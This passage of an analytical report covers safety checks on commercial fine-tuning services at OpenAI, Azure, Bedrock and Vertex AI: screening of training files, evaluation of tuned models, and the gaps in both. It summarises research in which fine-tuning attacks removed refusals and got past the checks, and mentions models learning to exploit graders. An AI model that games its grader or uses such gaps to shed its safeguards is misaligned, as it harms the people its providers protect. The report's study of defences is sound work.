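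Whatever the threshold, the result applies only to OpenAI's prompts and to requests very much like them, because the failure rate in these calculations is the rate on those prompts. If all of the prompts were in English, a pass would be little evidence of how a model trained on Korean customer-service calls responds to harmful requests in Korean. If they were all single questions, it would be little evidence of how the model behaves in long conversations. OpenAI has not published which of these cases its prompts cover. The evaluation also can't reproduce the setting where a customer will use the model, such as the instructions that the retailer sends with every request.

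### When the evaluation began

The announcement of 20 August 2024 shows that OpenAI was testing fine-tuned models by that date. It is less clear when the evaluation took its current form, with 13 categories, a threshold for each and an automatic block. OpenAI's changelog lists many small changes to fine-tuning, including the seed setting and support for labels on jobs, but no entry announces the evaluation.

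The guide links to the version of the Model Spec dated 8 May 2024, so OpenAI can't have written the sentence containing the link before then. It probably wrote the sentence before February 2025, when it published a new version, unless it chose not to update the link. The test could be older than the sentence, so the link is only weak evidence of the test's date.

Other evidence points to the later part of this period. In September 2024, OpenAI released a moderation model with two new categories of harmful text. One covered illicit advice, and the evaluation now has a category with the same name, so OpenAI may have drawn up the current list of 13 categories after that release. The unofficial copy of the guide, from about October 2024, has no section on safety checks and does not list the categories. According to the copy, a finished model "should be available right away", or in some cases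 after several minutes, but the evaluation in the customer's later log had been running for 11 minutes when it broke down. However, the copy lacks some of the expandable parts of the original, and guides often lag behind the services they describe.

Most likely, OpenAI was running some automatic test of finished models by August 2024 and introduced the 13-category version, or at least began telling customers about it, after September. It may have blocked models from the beginning without saying so.

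### Was it a response to the disclosures?

In its April, July and August announcements and its guide, OpenAI doesn't link the evaluation to any disclosure. The August announcement states only that OpenAI's mitigations are meant to prevent misuse of fine-tuned models.

OpenAI's testing of finished models was probably a response to the research, because it addresses a weakness that researchers had reported. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had shown that a training file could pass every screen and still produce an unsafe model, and they had proposed testing the finished model. Less than a year later, OpenAI said it was doing so in the same fine-tuning service. OpenAI knew about the problem because both this team and Zhan and colleagues had told it directly. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* had given it a further reason to add a second check.

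OpenAI may well have developed the evaluation for its own reasons. It had already tied wider access to GPT-4 fine-tuning to improvements in safety, and a company about to open its flagship model to every paying customer would want to test the fine-tuned models even if nobody had published a paper. The long and uncertain interval also weakens the link, since ten months is enough time for OpenAI to have developed the evaluation independently.

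The evaluation was probably a response to the disclosures of late 2023 taken together, but the evidence is weaker than for the GPT-4 filter that Zhan and colleagues described, because those researchers had tested the product before and after the change. Outsiders know only that the evaluation fits the disclosures well and roughly when it was introduced. They can't tell which of the three papers, if any, mattered most.

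## 2024 and 2025: What Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google did

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also let customers fine-tune closed models. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models on its cloud platform, Azure. Amazon offered one of Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting AI models from several developers, and Google offered its Gemini models on its cloud platform, Vertex AI. This limited what any one company could achieve by restricting access, because a customer whom OpenAI turned away could try another company, and could even try to train the same model on Azure.

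### Azure's two checks

Azure customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo from October 2023, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. A month earlier, Microsoft still required customers to register before using any OpenAI model on Azure. Early adopters tested GPT-4 fine-tuning privately for six months before Microsoft opened it as a public preview on 21 May 2024, at $102 per hour of training. OpenAI had required its own customers to apply for GPT-4 fine-tuning since November 2023 and had apparently not announced any change. A registered Azure customer may therefore have found it easier to fine-tune GPT-4 through Microsoft than through OpenAI.

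Microsoft introduced two automatic checks along with GPT-4 fine-tuning, one before training and one after. According to *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024), a Microsoft blog post, the company added them because customers worried that they might remove the model's protections by accident, and because it wanted to stop people from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes.

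Azure runs the first check when it imports the customer's data. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the check looks for four types of harm (violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm) and grades how severe the content is. If it finds content above a set severity, the training job fails, and the customer gets a message listing the types of harm. Severity matters because a film character's angry threat and a detailed description of torture are both violent, but only the second is a plausible reason to reject a file. OpenAI's screen seems to count violations instead of grading severity. Microsoft doesn't publish the severity level it uses, or whether one passage above that level is enough to stop a job.

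The second check comes after training, before the customer can deploy the model. Azure simulates a conversation with the model, grades the answers for the same four types of harm, and blocks the model if the rate of harmful answers is too high. Microsoft's *Transparency Note for Azure AI Studio safety evaluations* describes a similar tool that customers can use to test their own applications. One GPT-4 model produces adversarial prompts, and another grades the application's answers from "very low" to "high" risk and explains each grade. The check on fine-tuned models probably works similarly, since Microsoft says the check uses Azure's built-in safety metrics. A simulated conversation could reveal problems that a list of single questions would miss, though Microsoft doesn't say how long the conversations are.

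Microsoft announced this test three months before OpenAI's earliest known public mention of its own. But Azure's test covers only four types of harm, compared with OpenAI's 13 categories, and leaves out illicit advice. If the documentation is complete, a fine-tuned model that refused to write violent or hateful text but would help with fraud could pass.

Microsoft describes the checks as additional steps for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so they may not have applied to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the subject of the October 2023 disclosure. On the day it announced the checks, Microsoft also began letting customers deploy the last three checkpoints of a training run. Like OpenAI, it refers only to testing "the resulting model", so it may not test the earlier checkpoints.

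Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check. This is fair to customers with clean files, but someone testing the limits of the checks also pays nothing for a failed attempt. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not, and does not store the training data in connection with the evaluation. That protects customers' privacy but presumably makes a disputed verdict harder to review.

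### Rejected files on Azure

Customers complained about the first check. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024), a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes a GPT-4o training job that Azure refused in October because of violence in the training data, some of which came from films and television programmes. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) Cohen wrote a script that sent every message to OpenAI's Moderation API and deleted any conversation with a flagged message, but Azure rejected the cleaned file with the same error.

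The case shows that passing one company's classifier did not mean a file would pass another's, even when both companies were training the same model. It doesn't quite show that Microsoft was much stricter than OpenAI. Cohen's script defines a very low threshold of 0.001 but never uses it, so it removed only the messages that the Moderation API flagged at its ordinary settings. OpenAI also screened files with a GPT-4 system, which Cohen had not tried. Cohen also complained that Azure had not identified the offending rows, so the customer had to guess what to delete.

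Azure's error messages seem to have improved by 25 February 2025. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), posted that day, quotes one that gave a number after the type of harm, "violence (70)", and had a place for the line numbers of sample passages. Azure had rejected a validation file, so it was screening the examples that customers held back for testing as well as those they trained on.

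Ayala's organisation had Microsoft's approval to modify content filters, which check the prompts and answers of a model in use. Since November 2023, all Azure customers had been able to choose the severity at which these filters act. Ayala asked whether the approval could also cover the training check, because the organisation needed the flagged examples for a classifier it was building. The thread shows no reply, but the job had already failed despite the approval. This is consistent with Microsoft's documentation, which states that customers can't change the thresholds for evaluating fine-tuned models and that custom filter settings don't affect them.

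There is a good argument for keeping the two permissions separate. Microsoft can restore a content filter at any time because it is outside the model, whereas training changes the weights. Even if Microsoft trusts an organisation to handle violent text in one application, that doesn't mean the organisation should have a model trained on such text.

The argument is weaker for a classifier like Ayala's, which learns from pairs of a text and a label, such as a violent comment and the word "violent". The harmful text is in the request, and the model learns to give a harmless answer. A check that grades requests and answers alike will reject many such files, although training on them may do little to encourage harmful answers. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so Microsoft would still need to test the finished model, but it could do that without rejecting the file. The customers most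 likely to suffer from the present rule include those building safety tools.

### Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock

When Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic in September 2023, it promised self-service fine-tuning of Anthropic's models. In the early version, available from the first quarter of 2024, customers of AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) instead fine-tuned Claude models with a team of AWS experts. The experts helped to define the project, prepare the data and choose the tests. Anthropic's scientists also took part, much as OpenAI's staff did on its custom models.

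Amazon opened the first version of Claude fine-tuning that customers could run themselves as a preview on 10 July 2024. It covered only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family, and was available in only one of Amazon's data-centre regions, in Oregon. Customers had to ask to be considered, through their account team or a support ticket, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024). Neither Amazon nor Anthropic seems to have published the criteria for admission.

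The service became generally available on 1 November 2024, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Customers could start a job from Bedrock's web console with between 32 and 10,000 examples. To use the finished model, they had to buy Provisioned Throughput, computing capacity that AWS reserves for one customer. This requirement made a tuned Haiku more expensive to try than a tuned GPT-4o mini, which probably discouraged some casual misuse, but AWS did not present it as a safeguard.

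Anthropic stated in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that its fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 family's "low risk of harmful outputs". This was a stronger promise than OpenAI's, which was that screening would help preserve a model's safety features. Anthropic did not describe the technique or publish any test results with the claim. After the disclosures of late 2023, readers had reason to ask for test results. Anthropic may have had some, since it had been working on fine-tuned Claude models with Amazon's customers for months.

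AWS said less. Its own announcements discuss the security of the customer's data, explaining that Bedrock trains a separate copy of the model that only that customer can use. AWS's walkthrough of the new service, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*, goes from uploading a file to chatting with the finished model and doesn't mention a safety check.

AWS checked fine-tuning jobs, as its error messages and billing terms show. A 2026 version of *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes a message that appears when AWS's automated tests flag a job for material that may breach Anthropic's licence terms. AWS advises customers who see it to remove anything from their training data that conflicts with Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if that doesn't work.

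There is weaker evidence that AWS also tested the finished models. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, also in a 2026 version, AWS warns that it may bill customers for failed fine-tuning jobs if its automated tests find "model responses" that conflict with the developer's terms. This could refer to the example answers in the training file, but it more likely refers to answers from the trained model, since a job that AWS stopped before training would leave little to bill for. AWS does not publish the test questions, the categories of harm or the thresholds. Its billing rule, the reverse of Microsoft's, makes repeated probing expensive, but a customer with a legitimate file may have to pay for a false rejection.

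It is also unclear when AWS introduced these tests. A third-party copy of AWS's abuse-detection page from August 2024, during the preview, mentions neither fine-tuned models nor failed jobs. AWS added both to the page later, but it may have introduced the tests before then.

AWS may run classifiers on a fine-tuned Claude model's prompts and answers to detect harmful content. No person at AWS reviews the prompts and answers, and AWS neither stores them nor passes them to Anthropic. It may share only the classifiers' statistics, so Anthropic could learn that a customer's model was producing many flagged answers, but not what the answers were. From November 2024, Microsoft went further on Azure by using language models to review prompts and answers that its systems had flagged, with human reviewers where it thought them necessary.

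Anthropic's main demonstration of the new service was a version of Haiku trained to moderate internet forums by recognising insults, threats and explicit content. The training raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. The training file would have to contain a good deal of abusive text, much like the file from Ayala's organisation that Azure rejected. AWS does not explain how its own screen treats harmful text included only as examples to classify.

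### Why only Haiku

Neither Amazon nor Anthropic gave a reason for leaving out the larger Claude models. At least two explanations are plausible, and their predictions are similar.

One explanation is commercial. Anthropic advertised fine-tuning as a way to use Haiku, its cheap, fast model, for work that would otherwise need its larger models, Sonnet or Opus. Customers save the most by fine-tuning the smallest model, and the host spends less to keep a private copy of a small model ready for each customer.

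The other possible explanation is safety. A larger model that has lost its refusals can do more harm than a smaller one, so a cautious developer might offer only the smallest. Amazon's earlier programme slightly supports this. It was open to "Claude models" in general, with experts involved throughout, so Anthropic had no objection in principle to training the larger ones under supervision. But there are also commercial reasons to supervise large, expensive projects, and Anthropic never publicly linked the restriction to safety.

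In November 2024, when it invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic, Amazon said that AWS customers would be able to fine-tune new Claude models before anyone else could. Yet AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records no fine-tuning for new Claude models between late February 2025 and February 2026. In that period, Bedrock added at least six new Claude models without fine-tuning, from Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May to Opus 4.5 in November. AWS did add fine-tuning for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in September 2025. So Amazon and Anthropic either dropped or postponed the plan, and they don't appear to have explained why.

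### Gemini on Vertex AI

Google let customers tune much more capable models than Anthropic did. In September 2024, Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* used Gemini 1.0 Pro as its example. By December 2025, Google Cloud listed limits for tuning five newer models: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most capable of these, and offering it was equivalent to Anthropic letting customers train Sonnet or Opus.

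Access was also easy. By default, every Google Cloud project could run at least one tuning job at a time, and customers had to ask only to run more. A text-only job could have up to 10 million examples, a thousand times Bedrock's limit for Haiku. Google let customers choose an "adapter size", which suggests that it used LoRA, as Microsoft did. But in tests by Guo and colleagues, LoRA protected refusals in small jobs and not in large ones.

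Google's guide describes two ways to evaluate a tuned model. Customers can look at the training metrics or attach an automatic evaluation to the job, a feature that was still in preview and cost extra. A conscientious customer might use the automatic evaluation to look for harmful answers, but someone who had deliberately weakened the model's safeguards would have no reason to. The guide mentions no mandatory safety test and no screening of training files.

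As the case of Bedrock shows, a check may exist even if the provider's guide doesn't mention it. But in July 2025, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, who had used all three services, reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that OpenAI and Bedrock had moderation systems to prevent harmful fine-tuning and that Vertex AI did not. They had fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash on Vertex AI. Google may have added a check after they finished their tests, but its guide from December does not mention one.

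Google relied mainly on controls that act when someone uses a model. Its first protections are the default model and a set of filters that customers can't change, which Google Cloud describes as a general safety net. Customers can add Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which block responses above a threshold that the customer chooses. Fine-tuning can weaken the default model's protections, so the fixed filters matter more for a tuned model. The adjustable filters help a company protect its own users, but are much less useful against a customer who wants harmful answers.

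### Did any host act because of a disclosure?

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon, Anthropic or Google appears to have publicly tied a change in fine-tuning to a disclosure.

Of the four companies, Microsoft is the most likely to have been responding to the research, but the evidence is too weak to call this probable. The accidental loss of protections that AliciaFrame described is nearly the same as what Qi, Zeng and colleagues had reported seven months earlier, and Microsoft's test of finished models is one of the measures they had proposed. But the post attributes the concern to customers and cites no research, and the researchers had tested OpenAI's service, not Azure. The research may still have influenced Microsoft indirectly, since some of its customers had presumably read about it.

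The evidence that Amazon was responding to the research is weaker. AWS added the text about fine-tuned models after August 2024, when the first disclosures were almost a year old and the Haiku service was about to open to everyone. A company would need such terms for a new product anyway. Google is not known to have added any check on fine-tuning by the end of 2025 that could have been a response.

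The table gives the date a host introduced each measure or, where it says "by", the earliest date for which there is evidence of the measure.

| Host | Models customers could tune | Who had access | Training-file screening | Finished-model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-3.5 Turbo (October 2023), GPT-4 (May 2024), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), GPT-4o (August 2024) | Registered Azure customers (September 2023; later registration rules unknown). GPT-4 by private preview until 21 May 2024, then public preview | Four types of harm, graded by severity, for GPT-4 (May 2024) and later the GPT-4o models. Unknown for GPT-3.5 Turbo | The same four types, before deployment, for GPT-4 (May 2024) and later the GPT-4o models. Unknown for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
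| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku (July 2024). Other Claude models only with Amazon's experts (early 2024) | By request (10 July 2024), then generally available (1 November 2024) | Yes, by July 2025. Start date and thresholds unknown | Probably, by 2026. Start date, categories and thresholds unknown |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 1.0 Pro (by September 2024), 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash (by July 2025), 2.0 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 models (by December 2025) | Any Google Cloud project, with a default quota (by December 2025). Earlier rules unknown | None, according to Murphy and colleagues (July 2025). Unknown afterwards | Optional and run by the customer (by December 2025). No mandatory test known |

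## December 2024 to 2025: Preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

Until December 2024, customers who fine-tuned OpenAI's models sent examples of the answers they wanted, and OpenAI could screen those answers before training on them. That month it announced two further methods. In preference fine-tuning, the customer sends two answers to each request and marks the better one. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer sends requests and a grader, which is a program or a set of instructions for scoring the model's answers. The model writes those answers during training, so OpenAI cannot screen them before training.

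### Why OpenAI added them

The older method, supervised fine-tuning, suits tasks with one ideal answer that is easy to write down, such as code in a fixed format. When OpenAI (2024) launched preference fine-tuning on 17 December, it recommended the new method for creative writing, summaries and other work where quality is a matter of taste. The pairs of answers used for training could come from human annotators, from tests that show different answers to different users, or from another model. Trusted partners tried the method first, including Rogo AI, which makes an assistant for financial analysts. Supervised fine-tuning had worked poorly on questions unlike those in Rogo's training file, while preference fine-tuning raised accuracy on the company's own benchmark from 75% to over 80%.

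Reinforcement fine-tuning, by contrast, is for tasks where experts working separately would agree on the answer. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the examples of diagnosing a patient from their history and finding the relevant passages in case law. The method works only on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Training reinforces the chains that lead to high scores, so the customer doesn't have to write them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*, a researcher at Berkeley Lab used an early version to train o1-mini, a small reasoning model, to identify the genes behind rare diseases. The trained model did better than the larger and more expensive o1.

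### What a ranked pair contains

In OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the sample pair concerns the weather. A user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives the day's high and low temperatures, and the other consists of one vague sentence. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the technique behind preference fine-tuning, has this standard loss for a single pair:

loss = −log σ( β · [ (log p(b | x) − log p₀(b | x)) − (log p(w | x) − log p₀(w | x)) ] )

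Here x is the request, b is the better answer and w is the worse one. p is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that the customer can choose. Logarithms are natural. Each inner bracket is the change in one answer's log-probability since training began, so the loss falls when the better answer's log-probability rises relative to the worse one's.

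Before training, neither answer's log-probability has changed, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the better answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the worse one's by 3. The better answer is now about seven times as likely as before, and the worse one about a twentieth as likely. The difference between the two changes is 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss falls to about 0.47.

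With β at 1, the same movement would have cut the loss to 0.007, and changing the model further could barely reduce it. This is why OpenAI describes a high β, on its scale from 0 to 2, as conservative and a low one as aggressive. But even a high β keeps the model close to its old behaviour only on the customer's pairs, so it protects refusals no better than supervised fine-tuning does.

For a provider that screens files, the main new feature is the ranking. Suppose the furniture retailer pairs each courteous reply with a rude one and marks the courteous reply as better. Training on this file makes rudeness less likely, but training on the same text with the labels reversed would make it more likely. A screen that checks the text but ignores the labels can't distinguish the two files, so it will either reject the retailer's file for containing abuse or accept both. OpenAI has not said publicly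 whether its screen takes the ranking into account.

OpenAI's December announcement doesn't mention a safety check on preference fine-tuning, but the guide describes the same 13-category evaluation that OpenAI runs after supervised fine-tuning. According to the guide, customers also upload their files through the same process, so the files presumably pass through the same screening. OpenAI may run the evaluation twice, because it recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, then preference fine-tuning of the resulting model.

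OpenAI offered preference fine-tuning for GPT-4o from launch, at the same price per token as supervised fine-tuning, and said support for GPT-4o mini would follow soon. The announcement did not require developers to get approval or verify their identity. According to its changelog, OpenAI extended the method to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on 4 June 2025.

### How a grader trains a model

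In reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI's system repeatedly samples several answers to each request, scores them with the customer's grader, and updates the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the guide's example, a fictional company called Copernicus wants a model that answers questions about its security policy with a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. The grader gives half of the score for the right verdict, which a simple text comparison can check, and half for the explanation, which GPT-4o scores from 0 to 1 against written criteria.

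One question is whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. Its policy covers encryption in storage but doesn't mention transit, so the right verdict is "needs review". Below are three answers the model might give, with the explanation scores that OpenAI's sample criteria assign to similar explanations.

| Verdict and explanation | Verdict score | Explanation score | Total | Difference from average |
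|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Needs review", because the policy covers storage only | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.375 |
| "Needs review", because all data is protected with encryption | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 |
| "Yes", because Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.375 |

OpenAI calls its update a policy gradient but doesn't publish the exact rule. In a common version, the change to the weights is proportional to the sum, over the sampled answers, of

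(reward − average reward) × ∇ log p(answer | request)

where ∇ log p is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely. The first answer in the table would therefore become more likely and the third less likely, while the second would have no effect of its own. Then the system moves to the next question and repeats the loop.

The guide also gives measurements from a real job. In one step, the model wrote about 500 answers, using an average of 3,330 reasoning tokens on each. The job had 20 steps, so if they were all about the same size, the model wrote around 10,000 answers that didn't exist before training began. OpenAI runs the training, so it could examine these answers as they appear, but its guide doesn't mention such a check.

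OpenAI's *Graders* warns that a model can learn to exploit a weakness in its grader, so that it scores highly but does badly when experts judge the same answers. The company suggests comparing the grader's scores with the experts' scores. Neither shows whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI screens the training file "for product safety reasons" when the customer starts a job, and it also screens the test file. Each line in these files can include reference values for the grader, such as the right verdict and a model explanation, so screening them can reveal a good deal about an ordinary job. A training file may have up to 50,000 examples and a test file up to 1,000. Once a file has passed, the customer can use it again without waiting.

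The finished model then goes through the 13-category evaluation. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, an Alignment Forum post from about a month after the release, describes a job of roughly the smallest possible size, with 14 training and 6 validation inputs. The job took two hours, although the training should have needed only about 20 minutes. The remaining time included startup, data validation and the final policy evaluation. OpenAI doesn't bill customers for time spent on safety evaluations.

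Customers can also pause a reinforcement job to test the partly trained model. OpenAI then saves a snapshot, which must pass "a normal safety screening process" before the customer can use it. This rule is clearer than OpenAI's guidance on the checkpoints of supervised jobs, and it is sensible because a customer could otherwise get an unscreened model by stopping a job early.

The guide doesn't say whether OpenAI screens the checkpoints saved during a job in the same way as a paused snapshot. OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average reward on the validation questions, rather than the last three, so the selection depends on the customer's own grader.

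### Whether OpenAI checks the graders

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader partly shows what the customer intends. In June 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that, in experiments with an internal version of OpenAI's service, the behaviour a model learned depended on what its grader rewarded, and models trained with good graders never became misaligned. Checking customers' graders would therefore be useful.

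OpenAI's documentation describes no screening of graders. The reinforcement guide mentions screening only for training and test files. That screening can't cover the grader, since a customer may reuse an approved file in a later job, which could have a different grader. The graders guide requires a grader written in Python to be smaller than 256 kB, finish within two minutes and run without network access. A grader that relies on a language model can use only nine OpenAI models. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reported that companies could use outside models as graders, but OpenAI's list excludes them, and the Alignment Forum post also found that only OpenAI's models worked. These limits protect OpenAI's machines and keep the grading on its own systems, but they don't restrict what a grader may reward.

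OpenAI also lets customers validate a grader and try it on a sample answer before training. The reference pages for these functions, including OpenAI's *Graders*, list 14 error fields, all for technical faults such as an unreadable formula or a program crash. The closest to a safety check is a field for cases where the grading model refuses to respond. GPT-4o might refuse to apply openly harmful criteria, so its safety training provides some incidental protection, but not when the grader is a Python program.

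This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't advertise a check on graders, but weaker evidence that it had none, because the company had added its GPT-4 filter without announcing it. According to the Alignment Forum post, moderation was on by default for reinforcement fine-tuning, and OpenAI might be willing to remove it for safety research. The post doesn't specify whether this moderation covered graders, training files or both.

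A grader would be harder to screen than a file. OpenAI could have another model read written criteria, much as it already screens examples, but the purpose of a short program that returns a number may not be obvious from its text. A better method might be to run the grader on prepared answers and see which ones score highest. OpenAI's function for trying out a grader could already do this. Screening graders would also lead to false rejections. SafetyKit, an early customer described by VentureBeat, used reinforcement fine-tuning to enforce content-moderation policies, and raised its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) from 86% to 90%. A crude screen could reject its grader, much as Azure had rejected a file for Ayala's classifier.

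### Who could use reinforcement fine-tuning

OpenAI first offered reinforcement fine-tuning through a research programme, announced in December 2024 on the second day of its 12 Days of OpenAI. Enterprises, universities and research institutes could apply, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Introduces Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Build Domain-Specific Expert AI Models*. Participants got early access and were to help OpenAI improve the service before a public release planned for early 2025. OpenAI also ran a Pioneers Program, in which its staff helped a handful of selected startups train models for their three most important uses.

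OpenAI publicly released reinforcement fine-tuning on 7 May 2025. Its *Fine-tuning updates* limited access to verified organisations and to one model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. Customers who shared their datasets with OpenAI got a 50% discount. On the same day, OpenAI opened supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano to every paid tier, as Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* reported. A new customer therefore had to prove its identity to train o4-mini but not to train GPT-4.1 nano.

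Under a procedure OpenAI had introduced in April, someone on the account had to submit pictures of a government-issued ID and their own face to verify an organisation. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies, and that verification would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes a ban harder to evade because the same person can't immediately verify a new account with that ID. The Alignment Forum post describes the process as fast, with immediate approval.

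OpenAI was already using the identity check elsewhere before it applied it to fine-tuning. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on its developer forum, a participant reported that when o3 and o4-mini came out, customers in usage tiers 1 to 3 needed verification to use either model through the API. Customers in tiers 4 and 5 could use them without it, but with some features missing. The May rule therefore added a new condition only for customers in tiers 4 and 5, since those in the lower tiers already needed verification to use o4-mini at all.

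### Safety, cost or an early product

The research programme is the easiest of these limits to explain. OpenAI described it as a chance to improve the service before release, and an unfinished product is reason enough to start with a few selected users. In May the service still couldn't train on tasks that require several exchanges with a user or a computer, and customers in the highest tier could run only four jobs a day by default. The URLs of the functions for testing graders still included "alpha".

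OpenAI cited safety as its reason for the identity check, but it did not say it was responding to any disclosure, and I would not call that probable. Researchers had mostly shown the weakness of supervised fine-tuning, yet OpenAI left supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano open to unverified customers on the same day it required verification for o4-mini. OpenAI seems to have based the check on the model's capability rather than the risk of retraining it.

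Reinforcement fine-tuning was expensive, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have given cost as a reason for restricting access. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training, plus extra for grading with its models. The training step in its published example took about 12 minutes, so 20 such steps would take four hours and cost about $400, compared with $7.50 for a small supervised job on GPT-4o. Customers paid these costs, which weakens the argument that OpenAI restricted access to save money. A shortage of computing capacity would better explain the limit of four jobs a day, and perhaps the choice of a small model.

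It is unclear why o4-mini remained the only choice. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* guessed in December 2024 that customers would probably be able to train any of OpenAI's models this way. OpenAI's guide still listed only o4-mini when the company began to wind down fine-tuning in 2026, and the guide gives no reason. The technique can be used on much more capable models, since Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists GPT-5 in a private preview on Azure, alongside general access to o4-mini. Concern about misuse could explain why GPT-5 was limited to invited customers, but so could the fact that the service was costly and still being tested.

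## 2025: Independent tests of the checks and proposals for better ones

By the start of 2025, OpenAI was screening training files and testing finished models. Researchers found that fine-tuning could still remove a model's safeguards with both checks in place, although some older approaches now failed.

### Safeguards still came off

Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) reported a new fine-tuning attack in *No, of Course I Can!*, after which GPT-4o complied with 57% of harmful test requests and Claude 3 Haiku with 72%. The researchers released the paper as a preprint in February 2025, and a conference published it a year later.

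The preprint *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that, before fine-tuning, GPT-4o complied with 8.6% of harmful requests and Haiku with 1.3%. It also reports how older methods of removing safeguards performed on GPT-4o. OpenAI blocked the openly harmful training data, so its screen had evidently become stricter since October 2023, when it flagged none of 100 openly harmful examples. Three other methods got past the screen, but the resulting models complied with only 1.3%, 4.3% and 6% of the harmful requests, less than GPT-4o before fine-tuning.

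These percentages come from 300 test requests, so they represent 4, 13 and 18 harmful answers, compared with about 26 from the untuned model. Chance could easily explain the gap between 18 and 26, but not the one between 4 and 26. The preprint also says that cost kept the team from trying the older approaches on commercial models, yet one of its tables lists their scores on GPT-4o. It is therefore more reasonable to conclude that the older approaches no longer worked than that they made GPT-4o safer.

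The main result is much firmer, because 57% means about 171 harmful answers. GPT-4o judged which answers were harmful, and the researchers found similar rates when they checked several hundred by hand. If OpenAI ran its finished-model evaluation on every fine-tuned model, as its guide states, this model passed. The Haiku result contradicts Anthropic's claim, made months earlier, that its fine-tuning technique kept the risk of harmful outputs low.

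The team told OpenAI about the problem on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal report six days later. On 21 February, OpenAI paid a $2,000 bug bounty, a reward for privately reporting a flaw. Anthropic also confirmed that it understood the vulnerability, and both companies agreed to publication. OpenAI had not acknowledged any earlier disclosure about fine-tuning this clearly, but neither company announced a change to its service.

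There is good evidence that OpenAI did not fix the problem quickly. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (October 2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini reported reproducing the approach on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released almost two months after paying the bounty. They also reproduced several approaches that other researchers had published in 2023 and 2024, and these still got past OpenAI's checks on at least some models.

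In July 2025, Murphy and colleagues, a team led by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that fine-tuned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models would "fully comply" with requests for help with cyberattacks, other crimes, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They described the answers as detailed and high-quality, whereas earlier approaches had often made a model's answers worse. The 2023 studies had mostly measured whether a model complied, with less attention to how useful its answers were. The team also found that newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones.

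Murphy and colleagues concluded that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model should assume that they are also releasing its "evil twin", which is equally capable and has no safeguards. This is somewhat too strong for a closed model, since the provider can still monitor the twin and switch it off, but it is a sensible assumption when deciding which models to offer for fine-tuning. On that basis, Google was taking the largest risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (November 2025), customers could fine-tune Google's flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

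The same comparison lists safety mitigations as "in place" for both Anthropic and Google. It reports no test of them, and its source for Google is a guide to safety settings. By then, researchers had removed the safeguards of Claude 3 Haiku and several Gemini models, so the entry shows only that the companies had some protection.
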